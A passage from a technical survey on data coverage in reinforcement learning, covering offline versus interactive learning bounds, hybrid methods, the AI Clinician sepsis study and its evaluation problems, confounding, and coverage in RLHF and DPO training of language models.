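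The exponential growth comes from having to reach each state with a policy fixed in advance. With a simulator that can start in any state, 40 tests, one per stage and option, reveal the whole treatment. An adaptive learner also avoids the exponential growth. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives a rate of about SAH³/ε² episodes for interactive learning in finite environments. For 21 states, four actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 67 million episodes, compared with 110 trillion for the passive bound (again without constants and logarithms).

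A fixed dataset can have excellent coverage if a learner explored adaptively to collect it. In *reward-free exploration*, the learner does this before anyone has specified a reward, and the resulting dataset is good enough to plan for any reward. In finite environments, this requires more samples than learning for a single known reward, by a factor of S, the number of states.

### Knowing which experiment is missing

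A simulator solves the problem in small environments, but not in large ones with linear value functions. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* studies an offline learner under very favorable assumptions. The learner knows the full list of possible environments and can request data from any policies. For every state and action in the data, it receives the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if it had infinitely many records. The best policy's value function is linear in known features.

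In the example, a safe action gives a reward of ½ and ends the episode. Every other action is a mixture of d drugs, written as a vector a of length at most 1 with no negative entries. There is also a hidden mixture w of length 1. After mixture a, the episode continues with probability a·w/γ, capped at 1, and the same mixtures are available again. The reward for mixture a is max(a·w − γ, 0) in the good world and 0 in the bad world.

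After choosing a, the best achievable value is a·w in the good world and 0 in the bad one, so it is linear in a in both. Repeating w forever is therefore worth 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad one, and the learner has to decide whether to prefer it to the safe option, which is worth ½. Only a mixture very close to w can distinguish the two worlds, because all others give zero reward in both. With γ = 0.99, a full-length mixture has to lie within about 8 degrees of w to distinguish them.

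For two drugs, six well-chosen mixtures are enough to come that close to every possible w. In higher dimensions the target is a vanishingly small part of the space. The theorem says that the dataset needs at least

$$2^{-d}\Big/\,I_{1-\gamma^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2},\tfrac12\right)$$

different queries, where I, the regularized incomplete beta function, is the share of a sphere's surface that lies within that angle of w or of its opposite. For 21 drugs and γ = 0.99, this is about 275 billion.

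An interactive learner needs 22 trials. It gives each drug alone once and, because the feedback is exact, can calculate w from the 21 continuation probabilities. It then tries w to see whether w is rewarded. An offline learner whose log contains the same 21 single-drug records can also calculate w, but it can't run the trial that would show whether w is rewarded.

The 22 trials lose at most 11 units of reward in total compared with the safe action. If the good world is the real one, an offline learner that sticks to the safe action loses ½ in every future episode.

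This result is stronger in one respect than the 2020 lower bound of Wang and colleagues. No dataset of practical size makes its example solvable, whereas their example has so few states that adding the missing ones to the log would be enough. If the learner picks individual states and actions instead of policies, a variant of the new example remains exponentially hard even when the value of *every* policy is linear. But both versions need an unlimited horizon. With H steps, exact feedback and values linear in d features, dH queries are enough, because the learner can work backwards from the last step.

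### A few rounds of feedback

Yin and colleagues recommend "low-adaptive" exploration, in which the logging policy changes only a few times. This is a middle ground between a fixed policy and one that changes after every patient. An ethics committee could review two or three protocols but would struggle to review a new one every day.

In the ten-stage treatment, changing how options are chosen just once greatly reduces the number of patients needed. In the first round, 3,000 patients receive random options, which almost always reveals the correct options for the first five stages. In the second, another 3,000 receive those five options followed by random ones. The two rounds together identify the whole treatment about 98% of the time. A single log of random choices would need about 2.7 million patients to be as reliable. However, the treatment still fails for nearly all of the 6,000 patients,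 compared with at most 30 under full interaction.

Adding a fixed number of rounds of interaction to offline learning doesn't always make a problem tractable. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies learners that send their queries in K batches and see the results only after each batch. For some problems with d linear features, a learner limited to a polynomial number of queries needs at least on the order of log log d batches. Because log log d is below 5 even for a million features, the theorem hardly matters in practice.

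### Environments that are easy to explore

In environments like Chen and Jiang's maze, some data distribution covers every policy, but an offline learner benefits only if its logged data resembles that distribution. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an interactive learner benefits whenever such a distribution exists, even if the learner does not know what it is.

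They define the *coverability coefficient* as the best concentrability coefficient that any choice of data could achieve:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\max_{\pi,h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}=\max_h\sum_{s,a}\max_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a),$$

where h is the step. The second expression adds up, over all pairs, the highest probability with which any policy can reach the pair at that step. The two are equal for a simple reason. If a distribution μ has coefficient C, each of these highest probabilities is at most Cμ(s,a), so they add up to at most C. Conversely, making μ proportional to them gives a coefficient equal to their sum.

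In the ten-stage treatment, a policy can reach any of the four options at a given stage with certainty, so the coverability coefficient is 4. The random log has a coefficient of 4¹⁰ in the same environment. In a tree with four branches per step, a policy can reach any of the 4¹⁰ endpoints with certainty, so the coverability coefficient is also 4¹⁰. A random log is useless in both environments, but interaction makes only the treatment problem easy.

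The algorithm, GOLF, is a mirror image of the version-space method from the section on pessimism. It keeps every value function that fits the data so far, selects the one with the *highest* predicted value at the start, follows its greedy policy for one episode and adds the result to the data. If the candidate set is complete and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the accumulated shortfall over T episodes is at most of order

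$$H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,T\,\log(TH|\mathcal F|/\delta)\,\log T}.$$

The average shortfall per episode therefore falls like 1/√T, and the number of states doesn't appear.

The proof bounds how often an optimistic prediction can be badly wrong, which happens only if the new policy often visits state-action pairs that earlier policies rarely visited. Xie and colleagues treat a pair as unexplored until its accumulated visits reach C_cov times its weight in the ideal distribution. Summed over all pairs, visits to unexplored pairs contribute at most 2C_cov per step to the shortfall, however many pairs there are. For explored pairs, the squared errors on past data control the error on the new policy, much as in the offline argument. Xie and colleagues left open whether realizability could replace completeness here.

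The coverability coefficient doesn't rise when the observations include details that the robot's actions can't affect. A television playing in the background of the maze, for example, multiplies the number of possible camera images but leaves the coefficient the same.

Single-policy coverage has no useful counterpart in this theory. The best policy's own occupancy always covers that policy perfectly, so the "single-policy coverability coefficient" is 1 in every environment, including the tree, and does not measure how hard exploration is. Similarly, a perfect demonstration of the ten-stage treatment exists in principle before anyone has discovered the treatment, whereas an offline learner with single-policy coverage already has that demonstration in its data.

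Offline learning works if the data cover the Bellman errors of the candidate functions instead of raw probabilities. Xie and colleagues also found that this kind of coverage does not guarantee efficient exploration. Even when some distribution provides it for all policies with a coefficient of C, the number of episodes needed can be exponential in C or in the horizon, or proportional to the number of states, whichever is smallest. Their example relies on coverage that holds only on average across steps, and it might not work if each step had to be covered separately.

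GOLF explores by choosing policies that could still be excellent given the data collected so far. Its guarantee limits the total reward lost during learning but doesn't prevent any particular failure, so exploration can still be unsafe.

### Adding a little interaction to a large log

Hybrid methods combine recorded data with some interaction. Whether they need less data than purely offline or purely online methods depends partly on which data are counted. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a 2021 result by Xie and others that counts every episode, including those collected by the logging policy. By that count, combining the two sources does no better in the worst case than using the better one alone. The 2022 paper counts only new interactions and proves that, by this measure, a combination can beat both purely offline and purely online learning.

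In the treatment example, a log of 1,000 random patients usually reveals the first five options, which cuts the interactive learner's worst case from 30 failures to 15. That is a clear gain if the log already exists, but collecting it for this purpose would mean about 1,000 failures to avoid 15.

*Hybrid RL* (2022) presents a simple algorithm, Hy-Q, that runs fitted Q-iteration on the recorded and new data together, follows the resulting greedy policy for a while, adds the new transitions to the data and repeats. It needs neither pessimism nor optimism, because the two sources of data control the two errors that can make the greedy policy worse than the best one. If the recorded data cover the best policy, they keep the learner from underestimating its value. Running the greedy policy soon reveals any overestimate of that policy's value.

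In the earlier example, 999 patients took drug A and one lucky patient took the inferior drug B. Hy-Q starts with B, as an offline greedy learner would, but it receives data on the outcomes and will probably correct the mistake by switching to A after a few patients have been given the inferior drug.

Hy-Q also avoids the difficult optimization that optimistic methods such as GOLF require, because each round is ordinary regression. Its original analysis assumes that the environment has structure that limits how much there is to explore. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023) show in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* that a coverability condition can replace that assumption.

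*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) aims to prove a gain in the basic case of finite environments. It argues that the 2022 guarantee didn't establish one there and required data covering all policies. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) instead uses limited interaction to correct an already fitted value function. It assumes that the correction's error shrinks with the number n of online samples like n^{−β/(2β+k)}, where β measures how smooth the error pattern is and k is the number of quantities the pattern depends on. With β = 1, halving the correction's error takes 8 times as many samples if k = 1 and 1,024 times as many if k = 8.

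### Records from a different hospital

Most guarantees for hybrid learning assume that the log and the new interactions come from the same environment, as *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) points out. Real logs are often older or come from elsewhere. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in general, data from an environment with different transition probabilities can't reduce the worst-case number of new interactions needed for learning. Such data can reduce that number if the learner has some prior information about the difference.

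Suppose another hospital has a recording of the ten-stage treatment, but the right option here is different at two of the stages. An offline learner that copies the recording fails with every patient. An interactive learner can try the recorded option first at each stage. It then never fails where the recording is right and fails at most three times at each stage where the recording is wrong, so at most six times in total. Even if the recording were wrong at all ten stages, the learner would fail at most 30 times.

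*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for environments whose transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. The algorithm considers only weights that lie in two sets, one based on new data alone and the other based on all data and widened to allow for the difference between the old and new environments. If the old data are misleading, the second set is too wide to matter, and the bound on the shortfall is never worse than it would be without the old data.

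The log helps only if it is large and the environments are very similar. Let K be the number of new episodes and Δ the distance between the two sets of weights. Under good coverage, and leaving out constants, the log makes the shortfall grow more slowly than the usual √K only if it contains somewhat more than K episodes and Δ is somewhat below 1/√K. With 1,000 new episodes, Δ must be below about 0.03. If the log contains a million episodes and Δ is below 0.001, the shortfall grows only like log K. If coverage is weaker, Δ must be proportionally smaller.

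Good coverage here means that the data cover every feature direction, not just those the best policy uses. Zhang and Sinclair give a counterexample in which partial coverage fails. The best policy in the old environment may be poor in the new one, so detailed records of it can be worthless. They conclude that, in this setting, the offline phase should aim for precise estimates everywhere instead of being pessimistic. The main weakness is that the learner must know an upper limit on Δ beforehand. If the real difference exceeds this limit, the combined set may exclude the true weights and the protection no longer holds.

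### Asking the expert along the way

An imitation learner observes an expert's actions but no rewards. The classical argument for interaction is that an offline imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon, but this argument has weakened. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 showing that the apparent gap between offline and interactive imitation disappears if the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. The paper finds that interaction has a different advantage when the learner can't do this.

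An expert's policy can be much more complicated than its value function. A doctor might choose between two equally good drugs out of habit, depending on the ward, the weekday and who is on shift. A learner has to model all these habits to copy the doctor exactly, even though the value function simply assigns both drugs the same value.

Viano and colleagues prove that an offline imitator can't, in general, exploit a simple class of value functions. They construct problems with X states, only two decisions and two candidate value functions, one of which is always the expert's. Any offline imitator still needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations to come within ε of the expert. This is because a learner guided by values may achieve the same return by a different route and so reach states the expert never visited. In these problems, asking the expert once in one such state is enough.

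Their interactive algorithm, OVI, learns one step at a time. For step h, it follows the policy it has already learned for the earlier steps and asks the expert what to do in the state it reaches. It then looks for the candidate value function that makes the expert's answers look best compared with its own choices, and shifts its policy towards the actions this function favours. After many repetitions, no candidate shows a large advantage for the expert. The number of questions is of order

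$$\frac{H^5V^4\log(A)\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{\epsilon^4},$$

where V is the largest total reward and 𝒬 the set of candidates. It doesn't depend on the number of states or on how complicated the expert's habits are. A variant needs only 1/ε² questions but still 1/ε⁴ episodes, so halving the error takes four times as much of the expert's time and 16 times as many episodes under the unfinished policy.

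Even with interaction, a learner that can represent only the reward function, and not the expert's values, again needs on the order of X/ε rounds, because the reward function identifies good outcomes but not the actions that lead to them.

The experiments use four small simulated control tasks. The expert is a neural network with 64 units per layer, and the learners have between 2 and 64. When the learner has 64, ordinary copying from ten recorded episodes and DAgger, the standard interactive method, both work well. Both get worse as the learner shrinks, while OVI still performs well with 2 units per layer.

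In a real application, this kind of interaction means that a partly trained policy chooses the actions for part of each episode. The analysed version of OVI uses nothing that happens after the step where it queries the expert, so the expert could take over from there. The learner would then act alone only in steps it had already finished learning. The simplified version in the experiments does not allow this, because the learner runs whole episodes and queries the expert on all of them.

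## 2018 to 2026: checking a policy before it is deployed

The theorems so far assume a certain level of coverage. A hospital with a log and a newly learned policy instead has to find out how good the coverage is before anyone follows the policy, and usually it can't find out for certain. The best-known attempt to learn medical treatment offline shows how misleading the available checks can be.

### Why the log doesn't reveal the coefficient

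Coverage is easy to measure when there is only one decision. Over several steps, the coefficient also depends on how often the new policy would reach each state. Yin and colleagues set a separate condition on each part for evaluating a policy in a small environment. The largest ratio of action probabilities and the largest ratio of state frequencies must both be finite. An analyst can estimate the first ratio from the log by counting how often doctors took each recommended action. The second requires the state frequencies under the new policy, which nobody has run.

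Estimating those frequencies is an off-policy evaluation problem. Suppose the reward is 1 in some group of states and 0 everywhere else. The policy's value under this reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the share of time it spends in the group. Everything that makes off-policy evaluation hard therefore makes coverage hard to measure too. In the operation example from an earlier section, an analyst who groups similar-looking profiles would conclude that the coefficient is infinite, although it is at most 16.

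### What analysts measure instead

One substitute is the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give as reliable an estimate as the reweighted log does. If patient i has importance weight w_i, the usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With equal weights this is the number of patients, and if one patient has nearly all the weight it is about 1.

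For linear models, analysts can compute a *leverage score*, φᵀΣ_μ⁻¹φ, for each recommended action, which is proportional to the variance of the predicted outcome. In the earlier dosing example, a dose half a unit above the standard has a score of 13.5 and a dose three units above has a score of 451, which makes the standard error nearly six times as large. But a low score does not guarantee that there is enough data to evaluate a policy. In the 2020 example with one missing state per level, the missing states have a score of 20, the same as every recorded state and action, so analysts cannot detect the gap from the scores. Evaluating a policy there takes about ten billion records.

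Some methods fit the density ratio directly, which works only if the set of candidate ratios contains the right one. Others train several models and penalize actions for which the models' predictions differ. But models that share the same data and features can make similar predictions that are all wrong.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking density ratios and leverage scores before deploying a policy. If they suggest poor coverage, the analyst should report an interval for the policy's value and wait for more data before deploying. This is sensible, but good scores are much weaker grounds for deploying than bad scores are for waiting.

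### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses remain uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used offline reinforcement learning to find better doses.

The training data came from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital. The team divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' measurements into 750 clusters, which served as the states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 actions. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The team counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed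 the best policy for the resulting table.

They then estimated the policy's value by weighted importance sampling on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The AI Clinician scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. It would have given less fluid than the doctors did, and vasopressors 30% of the time rather than 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

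By a rough calculation, a score of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 1%. The discount was 0.99 per step, so if stays in the test hospitals were as long as in the Boston data, about 14 steps, a policy under which nobody died would score about 87. Actual practice, with 16% of patients dying in hospital, should score about 58, which is close to the estimate. It's hard to believe that different doses of fluids and vasopressors would save more than nine in ten of the patients who died, so the evaluation is suspect.

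### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined this kind of evaluation a few months before the AI Clinician appeared. Three researchers, including Komorowski, worked on both. Gottesman and colleagues learned a similar policy, with 750 states and 25 actions, from the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had received the recommended treatment at every step. Even a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

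As in the two-drug example, a full match becomes less likely with every step. The average stay was 13 steps, but the 25 matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7, so they were not typical. Even a random sample of 25 patients would estimate mortality, which was 21% overall, only to within about 16 percentage points.

The same selection effect made a policy of never treating anyone look best under one of the estimators, which kept only patients who received neither treatment. Those patients were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) makes the same point about a policy that withholds treatment from critical patients. Doctors rarely withhold it, so the critical patients who died after treatment get almost no weight, and the policy's estimated value is misleadingly high.

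Komorowski's team had tried to avoid discarding patients by evaluating a softened policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. Every patient then has a positive weight, but most of the weights can be tiny. If the 1% is spread evenly over 24 other actions, a single mismatch divides a patient's weight by about 2,400. If 25 of 3,855 patients match at every step, the others each mismatch exactly once, and the weights don't otherwise differ, the effective sample size is about 28.

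The weights can be extreme even after clipping. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), which evaluates a successor system called the AI Clinician II, clips each patient's weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰.

Low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendation is also weak evidence for the policy. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses and got a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero, as one would hope. But they got the same shape for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. All but the highest dose level are tiny compared with the largest doses in the data, so most recommendations are close to "no drug" on that scale, and the curve mainly reflects how ill the heavily treated patients were.

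The learned policy also depended on arbitrary choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the patients into 100 clusters, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The policies learned from the new clusters agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

### The reply, and what came later

Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in 2019. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that their system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They also defended their evidence, noting that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. A simulation with their model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with the real figure of 22.5%. They argued that if the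 evaluation favoured healthy, untreated patients, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

These arguments don't settle the question. A 5% share still allows a ratio of 20 at a single step, and in the other 237 states the ratio is at least that large. The simulation followed the doctors' choices, which the data cover automatically, so it didn't test the model's predictions for the new policy. The preference for vasopressors doesn't show that the importance weighting later used to evaluate the policy was fair, because the algorithm computed its doses from the transition table, without those weights.

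Later work suggests possible sources of that preference. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 argument that, for severely ill patients, common treatments have reliably low estimated values because many of these patients die, while a rare treatment can have a high estimate by chance. This is the problem of the 1,001 treatments from the section on pessimism. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), in which clinicians reviewed simulated patient histories, linked the high vasopressor doses to small samples. It also found that the model predicted implausible discharges, such as patients leaving while still on vasopressors.

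In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included some of the system's developers, checked it against hazards that clinicians had defined in advance. The system recommended fewer hazardous decisions than doctors made in three of four scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth. This test is useful because it doesn't rely on importance weights, but it can only find hazards that someone thought of.

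Other studies examined how doctors respond to such advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for patients drawn from 24 scenarios. Seeing the AI Clinician's suggestion changed their prescriptions considerably, and adding a simple explanation made no further difference. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026) scored critical-care physicians' choices against expert ratings. It distinguished treatments mentioned in the advice from neighbouring doses and from everything else, because advice can also influence decisions that don't follow it.

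These studies measure decisions and don't show whether patients live longer. Two recent reviews report similar limits in the wider field. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluids as retrospective.

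### Experiments in simulators

In a simulated task, researchers can check the offline estimate by running the finished policy. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) did this with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. One learner controlled the robot for a million steps. A second learner used the same algorithm and trained at the same time on the same records, but never controlled the robot. The second learner did much worse because it could not try the actions it overrated and correct its mistakes, as the first learner did.

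The offline learner did no better with a million steps of expert data. The records contained almost only good actions, so the network had to extrapolate the values of all the others, and some of its estimates were too high. The algorithm updates each value using the highest predicted value in the next state, so these overestimates kept spreading to earlier states, and the values diverged. The researchers called this extrapolation error and addressed it by considering only actions that were likely under a model of the data.

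Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested the error growth described in the section on the 2020 lower bounds. They took features from a neural network that had already learned the task and used them to evaluate a known policy by least squares. The data combined records from that policy with records from random or weaker ones. When half the records come from the policy itself, its concentrability coefficient is at most about 2, which is excellent coverage, but errors still grew substantially. Adding records from other policies could make the estimates worse. They concluded that the method is stable only when the data differ very little from what the evaluated policy would produce. Good coverage was apparently not enough for accurate estimates, and features that suit the task don't guarantee completeness.

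In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard benchmark datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On many datasets, offline algorithms still learned policies that performed well. A pessimistic learner avoids situations that are missing from the data, whatever the rewards are. In the hopping task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the long episodes in the data mostly show the robot staying upright. A policy that remains within the data for as long as possible therefore also has to keep the robot upright.

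So a high benchmark score doesn't show that an algorithm has learned anything from the rewards. The same bias also might not help in a hospital, where a long record often belongs to a patient who isn't recovering.

### Choosing between trained policies

Any practical method has settings that someone has to choose, such as the size of the network or the strength of the penalty. In supervised learning this is easy, because one can compare the trained models on held-out data. Offline reinforcement learning has no equally reliable test. Jiang and Xie point out that the standard methods can't choose between two candidate value functions, even when one is exactly right, without a second set of functions to estimate the Bellman error. One could instead evaluate the finished policies with a fitted value function, but that evaluation also has settings to choose.

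The tournament described earlier was designed for this situation. Jiang and Xie mention a simpler 2025 method for policy evaluation that also compares candidates. Both methods need coverage conditions that are hard to interpret.

Choosing the highest estimate among many candidates adds a bias. If 500 policies are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate will be about 15 points too high on average. Komorowski's team chose the AI Clinician from 500 candidates using the lower end of each policy's confidence interval, then tested it on data from other hospitals. Testing on a second dataset removes this selection bias, but matching patients are still rare.

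Benchmark studies often avoid the problem by testing policies in the simulator, which strictly offline learning doesn't allow. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found that earlier work frequently tuned its settings this way, often without documenting how much. They proposed that researchers report this interaction as a tuning budget. A hospital can't tune this way without trying policies on patients, so its results are likely to be worse than the published scores.

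Offline reinforcement learning does much better on benchmarks than worst-case theory would suggest, but partly for reasons that don't carry over to hospitals. The simulators are often nearly deterministic, many datasets come from fairly good policies, and researchers can discard policies that fail. Outside a simulator, failures are harder to notice. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) warns that these algorithms can settle on poor policies without any diagnostic sign.

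### Changing only what the data support

A more modest aim is to keep the old policy wherever there is little data. Laroche and colleagues developed a method for this in 2019, called *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping*. It counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If the count is below a chosen threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

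Suppose doctors treat a certain kind of patient with drug A 60% of the time, B 35% and C 5%. In 1,000 records, 70% of patients on A recover and 80% of those on B, and the threshold is 100 records. C has only 50, so the new policy still gives C to 5% of patients and gives B to the other 95%. The change in the recovery rate is

$$0.95\times0.80-(0.60\times0.70+0.35\times0.80)=0.06.$$

Both policies give C equally often, so its recovery rate cancels out when they are compared. The improvement is 6 percentage points, apart from sampling error, whether C helps or harms patients. With several decisions in a row, the cancellation is only partial, because the new policy also changes which states patients reach.

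The AI Clinician's minimum of five records was a crude version of the same idea. If five patients receive a treatment and all survive, a mortality rate as high as 45% is still consistent with the data at the usual 95% confidence level. Gottesman and colleagues recommend a stricter version, in which researchers consider only actions with enough data and policies similar to what doctors already do. They doubt that the records will reveal an excellent treatment that nobody has tried. This approach gives up larger possible benefits for a credible evaluation.

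### When the records leave something out

All these checks assume that the recorded state includes every *confounder*, meaning any factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half of them are pale, which nobody recorded, and the pale patients are much sicker. Doctors notice the pallor and usually give those patients a drug that would help any patient a little.

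| | Pale patients | Other patients | All patients in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 180 of 450 died (40%) | 4 of 50 died (8%) | 184 of 500 died (**36.8%**) |
| Did not receive it | 25 of 50 died (50%) | 45 of 450 died (10%) | 70 of 500 died (**14%**) |

Giving the drug to everyone would lower mortality from the current 25.4% to 24%, while withholding it from everyone would raise mortality to 30%. But from the last column, a learner would conclude that the drug increases mortality and predict that withholding it from everyone would lower mortality to 14%. It would make this error even though coverage looks excellent, with 500 records of each choice and a coefficient of 2. Pessimism doesn't help, because more data only narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong values. Baseline bootstrapping doesn't help either, because both counts are far above any reasonable threshold.

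Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can verify that the data contain all the confounders. Someone who knows the disease and the ward has to judge whether the records include the reasons for the doctors' decisions. If nobody can, an analyst can still calculate the best and worst outcomes consistent with the data. Of the 500 untreated patients, 70 died. Without the drug, anywhere from 0 to 500 of the other 500 might have died, so overall mortality could be anywhere from 7% to 57%. Mortality under current practice lies inside this range, so a learner that allowed for hidden confounders would keep current practice.

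Conditions can also change after the data are collected. The AI Clinician was trained on Boston records from 2001 to 2012 and tested on records from 128 other hospitals, which end in 2016. Testing at other hospitals helps show whether the policy depends on local practices, but it cannot show how the policy would perform after later changes in treatment or patients.

Records can miss rare harms even when nothing changes. Suppose a treatment kills one patient in 10,000 and doctors used it for 5% of the 17,083 Boston admissions, or about 850 patients. The chance that the records contain no such death is about 92%. If a new policy then gave the treatment to 100,000 patients, about ten would die from it, and those deaths would probably be the first evidence of the danger.

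## 2024 to 2026: coverage in the training of language models

A hospital can't tell from its log how often a new policy would reach a given state. A language model that only writes text avoids part of this problem, because anyone with full access to the model can compute the probability that it writes a given answer.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. Since nothing else happens between tokens, theorists usually treat a whole answer y to a prompt x as a single action. The *reference model* π_ref, the model before the training in question, takes the place of the behaviour policy. Coverage then depends on the ratio

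$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the correct answer to a question has 20 tokens. The reference model gives each one a probability of 0.7, and a better model gives each one 0.95. The reference model writes the answer about once in 1,250 attempts, and the better model about once in three. The ratio of the better model's probability to the reference model's is 1.36 for each token but 449 for the whole answer.

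Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the states form a tree. The ratio for an answer is therefore a product of one-step ratios, like the trajectory weights in the first section. A ratio of 1.05 per token grows to about 17,000 over 200 tokens, so keeping a model close to the data token by token doesn't guarantee good coverage.

The theory uses both the largest ratio, which is the usual concentrability coefficient, and the average ratio over the answers that the target model writes:

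$$C^\pi=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A prompt often has many correct answers, and a policy needs to give only one of them. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the smallest average ratio an always-correct policy can have is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the reference model's chance of answering a prompt correctly. If p is 50% for half the prompts and 1% for the other half, this minimum is 51, of which the harder prompts contribute 50.

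### Fixed comparisons and fresh answers

Developers often train models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the usual statistical model assumes that a hidden reward determines how likely each answer is to win. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) first fits a reward model to these comparisons. The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the fixed pairs. Both methods aim to maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio:

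$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved that the two methods need different coverage, although some early work described them as equivalent because of their shared objective.

The counterexample from Song and colleagues has three possible answers, and the reference model produces only the first two. Suppose it produces each half the time and both are equally good. The DPO loss depends only on how these two probabilities change relative to each other, so it stays the same if the trained model lowers both by the same factor and gives the remainder to the third answer. Song and colleagues show that the problem persists even if the rewards implied by the trained model are almost exactly right on the data. With β = 0.1 and an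 error of 0.01 in each implied reward, the third answer can get a probability of 9.5%. The trained model's KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, because the reference model never produces that answer.

In RLHF, about one fresh answer in ten would be the third one and would incur the penalty. In general, if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. Keeping the reference model unchanged incurs no penalty, so training changes it only if the predicted reward rises by at least as much as the penalty, and the reward can't rise by more than 2R.

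If the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on the reference model's answers, the loss under RLHF is at most of order Cε, where C is the largest ratio for any model within that KL limit. The bound for DPO has the same form, but its C is the largest ratio for any model, including those outside the limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of ten tokens, that C is at least about 10⁴⁷, since the reference model has to divide its probability among about 10⁴⁷ possible answers.

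The fresh answers in this comparison need no new human judgments, because the reward model is still trained only on the old data. Song and colleagues used this in a hybrid method, HyPO, which trains on the fixed pairs as DPO does but estimates the KL penalty from fresh, unlabelled answers. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Its win rate was still lower than those published for full RLHF.

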